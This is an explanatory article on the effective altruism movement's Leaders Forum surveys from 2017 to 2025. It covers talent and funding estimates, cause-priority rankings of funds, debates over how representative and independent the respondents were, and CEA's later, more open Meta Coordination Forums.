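From 2018, the balance between money and people moved the other way. In *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), 80,000 Hours estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion, and that funding had grown faster than the number of people. It expected more demand for people who could run big projects, evaluate grants and find good ways to spend large sums. Over a third of the money, $16.5 billion, belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, so the estimate was soon out of date.

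The forum later became the Meta Coordination Forum, according to *Leaders Forum*, the EA Forum's reference entry on the series. At the 2024 meeting, Rethink Priorities asked 25 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how valuable it would be to recruit for each skill over the next five years. Leadership and strategy had the highest average, at 6.8, and management, government and policy expertise, and media skills also scored highly. Philosophical training averaged 3.0. Generalist research was also among the lower-rated skills, though it had been one of the three main needs of the 2018 respondents' own organisations.

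The evidence of a lasting need is therefore strongest for management and government expertise, while philosophy has stayed at the bottom. The comparison is rough because rating every skill is a different task from picking six, and because the organisers chose the 2024 attendees with a particular focus on branding and funding.

The 2024 survey also separated values that the 2018 question had combined. On average, respondents valued hiring their first choice instead of their second at $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. They valued hiring their first choice instead of leaving the post empty at $272,222 for a junior post and $1,450,000 for a senior one. These averages are much lower than those of 2018, but Rethink Priorities notes that the older question was about an existing employee doing no work of any kind for three years, with no allowance for a replacement. The median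 value of hiring a second-choice junior candidate instead of leaving the post empty was $95,000, which may barely cover the cost of hiring. An organisation that wants more staff could therefore have good reason to leave a junior post empty when its first choice declines the job.

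## Whom the survey represented and how much weight it deserved

80,000 Hours advised readers of the 2018 results to move their own views towards the respondents' answers, though sometimes only slightly. Rob Wiblin, its director of research, had been more direct under its announcement of the 2017 survey, where he wrote that if the respondents' preferences surprised someone, that was "a reason to update in their direction", even if the person did not act on it yet.

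The case for deferring to the respondents assumes that they had thought harder about causes than most members of the movement, that the sample gave a fair picture of what such people believed, and that the respondents formed their views at least partly independently. If so, someone who has spent a few evenings on the question should move some way towards the views of people who have spent years on it. Independence matters because if thirty people all trust the same two colleagues, their agreement is little stronger as evidence than the opinion of those two.

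### Objections to the sample

Two months before the 2018 results came out, Joey Savoie argued in *Problems with EA representativeness and how to solve it* that a similar group, "EAG leaders", would be unrepresentative to survey, because a single organisation chose them and they generally shared its view of which cause mattered. Savoie accepted that long-standing members might be better informed than newcomers, but wanted to identify them by more objective measures, such as years of involvement or the percentage of income donated. Savoie also suggested surveying every organisation that more than half of the wider community regarded as an EA organisation.

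Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe replied for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) the same month. They were writing about CEA's events and publications, but they had the same problem and admitted they were unsure whom CEA should represent. Following everyone who identified with effective altruism might require CEA to work on problems that experts thought unimportant, while following community leaders might lead it to neglect what the great majority of members cared about. They expected some mixture to be best but did not know how to construct one.

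In the comments, Vaughan described longtermism as an emerging "intellectual consensus in the movement". A commenter pointed out that in the 2017 EA Survey, which was open to anyone who identified with effective altruism, more people had put poverty first than AI and all other far-future work combined. Vaughan replied that the remark referred to "influence-weighted opinion", and conceded that it might be wrong. The leaders' survey was also closer to a measure of influential people's opinions than of members' opinions, and its organisers decided who counted as influential.

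Jacy Reese, who had answered the 2017 survey, complained about its mix of respondents. Reese counted 14 from organisations that worked on the movement itself or across causes, 12.5 from organisations focused on the far future, 3 from poverty organisations and 1.5 from animal organisations, and was not surprised that the first two kinds of work had ranked highest. Reese partly blamed the inclusion rule, because work on the far future is a newer field than work on poverty and more of its organisations were young enough to qualify.

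Wiblin defended the rule as a natural way to group organisations and thought the main weakness was that GiveWell's staff had supplied one vote and no numerical estimates. Wiblin also noticed that people who specialised in one cause were more likely to skip the question about funds, which could bias the answers. 80,000 Hours kept the rule in 2018.

### 80,000 Hours' checks

In 2018, 80,000 Hours tested for a biased sample by recalculating the results with one vote per organisation, divided among that organisation's respondents. It found no substantial change in its conclusions. This addresses the concern that four people from Open Philanthropy had outvoted one from GiveWell, but not Reese's objection, because the organisations that the rule excluded had no votes to reweight.

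80,000 Hours also argued that the respondents' own fields were weak evidence of bias. Many more of them worked on the long-term future than on poverty, but people who become convinced that a cause matters most tend to work on it. This is a fair point, although the same pattern would appear if CEA had preferred to invite longtermists.

The extra survey of animal and poverty staff was more informative. Thirteen people replied, but two said they knew too little about the long-term future to judge that fund. The other 11 ranked all four funds; six worked on animal welfare and five on poverty. 80,000 Hours reasoned that if these people preferred their own causes, the main result must depend on debatable choices about whom to ask. If they rated the long-term future at least as highly, that would suggest general agreement.

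| Fund | Median score, main sample | Median score, animal and poverty staff | Median score, both samples pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future | 167 | 100 | 100 |
| EA Community | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | 133 | 23 |
| Global Health and Development | 5 | 33 | 10 |

The replies fell between these two outcomes. Animal welfare staff gave 64% of their votes for the best fund to Animal Welfare and none to Global Health and Development. Poverty staff gave 40% to Global Health and Development, 30% each to Long-Term Future and EA Community, and none to Animal Welfare. Together, the eleven staff gave 47% of their votes for the best fund to Long-Term Future or EA Community, both outside their own fields. But the poverty staff were sharply divided over Long-Term Future, which also received half of their votes for the worst fund.

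Pooling the two samples cut Long-Term Future's median from 167 to 100, equal to EA Community's. Both funds still scored more than four times as high as Animal Welfare and ten times as high as Global Health and Development, and Long-Term Future kept 54% of the first-place votes. 80,000 Hours took this as some evidence that its finding was robust.

The test was not demanding, because one group had eleven people and the other had 27. Even if all eleven had chosen Global Health and Development, Long-Term Future would still have led by 18 votes to 13. Giving the two groups equal weight is a harder test. Long-Term Future then gets about 44% of the vote, EA Community 24%, Animal Welfare 20% and Global Health and Development 13%.

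The preference for the first two funds over Global Health and Development is therefore reasonably robust, but Long-Term Future's lead over EA Community is not. The ratio of the highest median to the lowest also falls from about 33 to 10. The extra sample consisted entirely of effective altruists, so the check doesn't show how other experts in global health or animal welfare would have answered.

### Whether the respondents knew better

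Leaders could be wrong even if the survey sampled them fairly. 80,000 Hours considered why its respondents differed from ordinary members, and one explanation was that they had learned more, since they worked on these questions full-time and had met arguments for longtermism that many members had not. Almost everyone outside the movement starts out caring more about poverty than about future generations, and effective altruism's early publicity had focused on poverty, so people who joined and read little further would probably keep that priority.

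80,000 Hours also listed less flattering possible explanations. People who see themselves as intellectual leaders have an incentive to believe things that make their movement look original or controversial. They may follow fashion, prefer a compelling abstract argument to a solvable problem, or play down popular kinds of altruism to set themselves apart. Organisations may also hire people who already share their unusual ideas. The votes on the funds cannot show which explanation is right, since senior people would favour the long-term future under any of them.

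80,000 Hours also asked respondents how they had first discovered effective altruism. The 29 who answered mentioned the philosopher Peter Singer eight times, more than any other source, and LessWrong six times. Singer is best known for his arguments about global poverty and animals, so a good number of respondents had probably become longtermists later. They may have changed their minds because the arguments for longtermism were good or because their colleagues had already accepted them.

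Reese worried about the second possibility. He wrote that if two people favour the far future entirely because of philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation of how many beings could live in it, a survey should count one weighty argument rather than two supporters. Reese proposed asking leaders to rate particular arguments, or at least to say how much they relied on their peers. Wiblin agreed that the movement should beware of an "information cascade", in which people adopt a view because others have.

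Before the 2023 forum, CEA asked invitees how far their organisation's priorities deferred to Open Philanthropy. The average answer was 4.4 on a scale from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference). This was a different group five years later, and 80,000 Hours reported no similar question in 2018, but Open Philanthropy already had the largest group of respondents that year. The 37 responses in 2018 probably reflected far fewer than 37 independent judgments, and 80,000 Hours warned that many respondents had answered quickly, from instinct.

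### Comparison with the wider membership

80,000 Hours itself pointed out that its respondents disagreed with the wider EA membership about cause priorities. In the 2017 EA Survey, 41% of 1,450 people named poverty reduction as their top priority. Poverty was again the most popular single cause in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, where 2,455 people gave a view on at least one cause. Critics of the leaders' surveys often cite these results, but the EA Survey's questions differed from those put to leaders.

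The EA Survey listed AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks separately, while 80,000 Hours gave its respondents one fund for all of them. The EA Survey therefore split the longtermist vote among four options but kept the poverty vote in one. When Rethink Priorities combined the four options, poverty's lead shrank substantially but did not disappear.

A top priority is also different from the best use of the next $1,000. Someone can believe that poverty is the most important problem but that a smaller, neglected field would do more with an extra donation. Also, 16% of respondents to the 2018 EA Survey marked several causes as the top priority, although they were told to choose one. Leaders and members did differ, but comparing 41% for poverty with one or two votes out of 27 exaggerates the difference.

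More involved members had priorities closer to those of the leaders. Members of the EA Forum, about a fifth of the sample, chose AI more often than other respondents, and chose poverty and climate change less often. Involvement explains only part of the variation in priorities, since none of Rethink Priorities' statistical models explained more than 17% of it.

### Todd's analysis of the most engaged members

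The best evidence that the leaders resembled a larger group comes from Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours. *New data suggests the 'leaders'' priorities represent the core of the community* (2020) used the 2019 EA Survey, in which people rated their own engagement from 1 to 5. About 450 of the 2,100 who answered chose 5. Todd guessed that 40% of people this engaged had taken the survey, which would put their total number at around 1,000.

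Of this group, 48% named a longtermist cause as the most important and 24% a near-term one. Invitees to the 2019 Leaders Forum wanted 54% of resources to go to longtermist causes and 24% to near-term ones. When Todd added people at level 4, the survey figures became 43% for longtermist causes and 33% for near-term ones. At level 3, the most popular causes were poverty (29.8%) and climate change (19.5%). Users of the EA Forum, whom Savoie had suggested as a representative group, also had priorities similar to the leaders'. Todd concluded that the real divide was between the core of the movement and its newer or moderately engaged members.

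The agreement is looser than it looks from the percentages, because the leaders divided up resources while the members each named a top cause. If everyone in a group thought AI mattered most but wanted half the resources to go elsewhere, AI would score 100% on the members' question and 50% on the leaders'. Todd acknowledged this difference and also a danger of circularity, because the description of level 5 mentions working at an EA organisation. Some people may therefore have been in both groups.

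Several readers raised the deeper problem that the core might agree with the leaders because people who disagreed had left. Savoie had predicted this in 2018 for the EA Global conferences, writing that after a couple of years a survey could show that the average attendee favoured a particular cause, but only because everyone else had stopped coming. A commenter on CEA's reply to Savoie likewise expected that any view CEA promoted would eventually become the consensus, as people it did not appeal to left.

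Todd agreed that departures might be a factor, but thought the problem in that case was that people were leaving because the core focused on unusual causes, not that the leaders misrepresented the core. One commenter knew many more people who had come round to longtermism than had left because of it, but was not sure this held across the community. David Moss, who worked on the EA Survey, had data that partly supported this. Many respondents had switched to longtermist causes, especially AI, and support for poverty as a cause had fallen since 2017, though the views of EA Forum members had been more stable. But Moss thought it quite possible that other people had been leaving since before 2017, when the comparable data began, and a survey of current members is a poor way to count people who have left.

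Some apparent conversions were also insincere. Another commenter described being agnostic about longtermism but putting the community's preferences first, and suspected that others had felt obliged to appear longtermist to keep their access to the community. Changes of mind clearly explain some of the agreement Todd found, but it is unknown how much of the rest came from people leaving or keeping quiet.

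### Influence and secrecy

Critics also feared that CEA and a small circle around it were steering the movement towards longtermism. CEA eventually admitted some of this. In 2019 Max Dalton, its interim director during that year's forum, wrote that CEA had a history of promoting longtermism "in somewhat underhand ways". His example was an "EA handbook" that he had published as an introduction to the whole movement, but which probably gave too much space to AI safety. He had not consulted enough researchers who were not longtermists. A reader whom Savoie quoted had calculated that AI took up 45.7% of the handbook's pages about causes.

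Dalton also conceded that the staff's own networks had probably biased the invitations somewhat, and that calling the event a "Leaders Forum" was probably a mistake. Dalton added that CEA had presented the 2019 results as if readers should adopt the leaders' priorities, when they only showed the opinions of "some people that CEA staff think it's useful to get together". These remarks were about 2019, but they also apply to the 2018 article, where the heading above the fund results begins "EA leaders believe".

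As an example of a better method, Dalton imagined paying an independent contractor to find people who had spent more than two years comparing causes full-time, and then surveying them. This would have tested the claim of expertise much more directly than surveying people who worked at certain organisations.

The survey's influence is easiest to trace in career advice, where 80,000 Hours used it to support its recommendations. There is much less evidence for the suspicion that CEA chose its 2018 guests to get a longtermist result. In 2019 a critic named seven organisations that seemed to be missing from the survey, and CEA replied that it had invited people from three of them, who had not come or had not filled in the survey.

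CEA kept the full list private at some organisations' request. One reader called this "a pretty bad thing to trade a lot of transparency for" and thought CEA should either disclose such a meeting fully or keep it secret. Someone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) disagreed, because an all-or-nothing rule might stop CEA from sharing anything. Without the list, outsiders also cannot tell whether a cause had few respondents because CEA invited few of its people or because those it invited did not reply.

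### The later forums

CEA dropped "Leaders" from the event's name in 2020, calling it the Coordination Forum. EA Forum's *Meta Coordination Forum* explains that the new name emphasized coordination and decision-making instead of leadership. In 2022 the event became the Meta Coordination Forum. The movement uses "meta" to describe work on building and guiding the movement itself.

CEA also became more open about who came. *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (2023) names many of the 43 people who planned to attend and describes an attempt to make the group roughly representative of the different kinds of meta work. When the organisers published that year's survey, they warned that it did not represent "the views of EA" and that the attendees were not a collective decision-making body. They also asked the wider community many of the same questions, but only 36 people answered.

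CEA's *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (2024) names 31 people and cautions that they are "not a canonical list" of the movement's leaders. *Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (2024) reports that 39 people attended. A commenter objected to letting anyone stay anonymous, arguing that people should shape the movement only if they accept scrutiny. Another replied that excluding people who wanted anonymity would barely reduce their influence, since they had most of it outside such events. CEA thought that some useful guests would stay away if it insisted on publishing their names.

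Results varied widely between the surveys at these two forums. In 2023, invitees wanted about 74% of the community's work to go towards reducing existential risk or otherwise improving the long-term future. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* reports an average of 45.2% for longtermist causes a year later, slightly less than the 46.4% for near-term work on humans and animals combined. A change in wording may explain part of the fall. But CEA had also chosen the 2024 guests with branding and funding in mind, and a different guest list seems a likelier explanation than so many people changing their minds within a year. Rethink Priorities reported that a grant-maker had warned, before the project began, that readers might defer too much to the results.

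Will MacAskill, one of CEA's founders, wrote a memo for another CEA forum in 2025 and later expanded it into a public argument. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that the movement should help society through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. This would include work on neglected problems such as the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of power, alongside continued work on global health, animals and AI safety. A public argument whose reasons readers can examine is closer to what Reese had wanted than a count of leaders' votes. MacAskill also remarked that "very few people, now, are actually focused on cause-prioritisation". If so, the case for deferring to the movement's leaders about causes is weaker than it was in 2018, when eight of the 37 respondents worked on meta-research.
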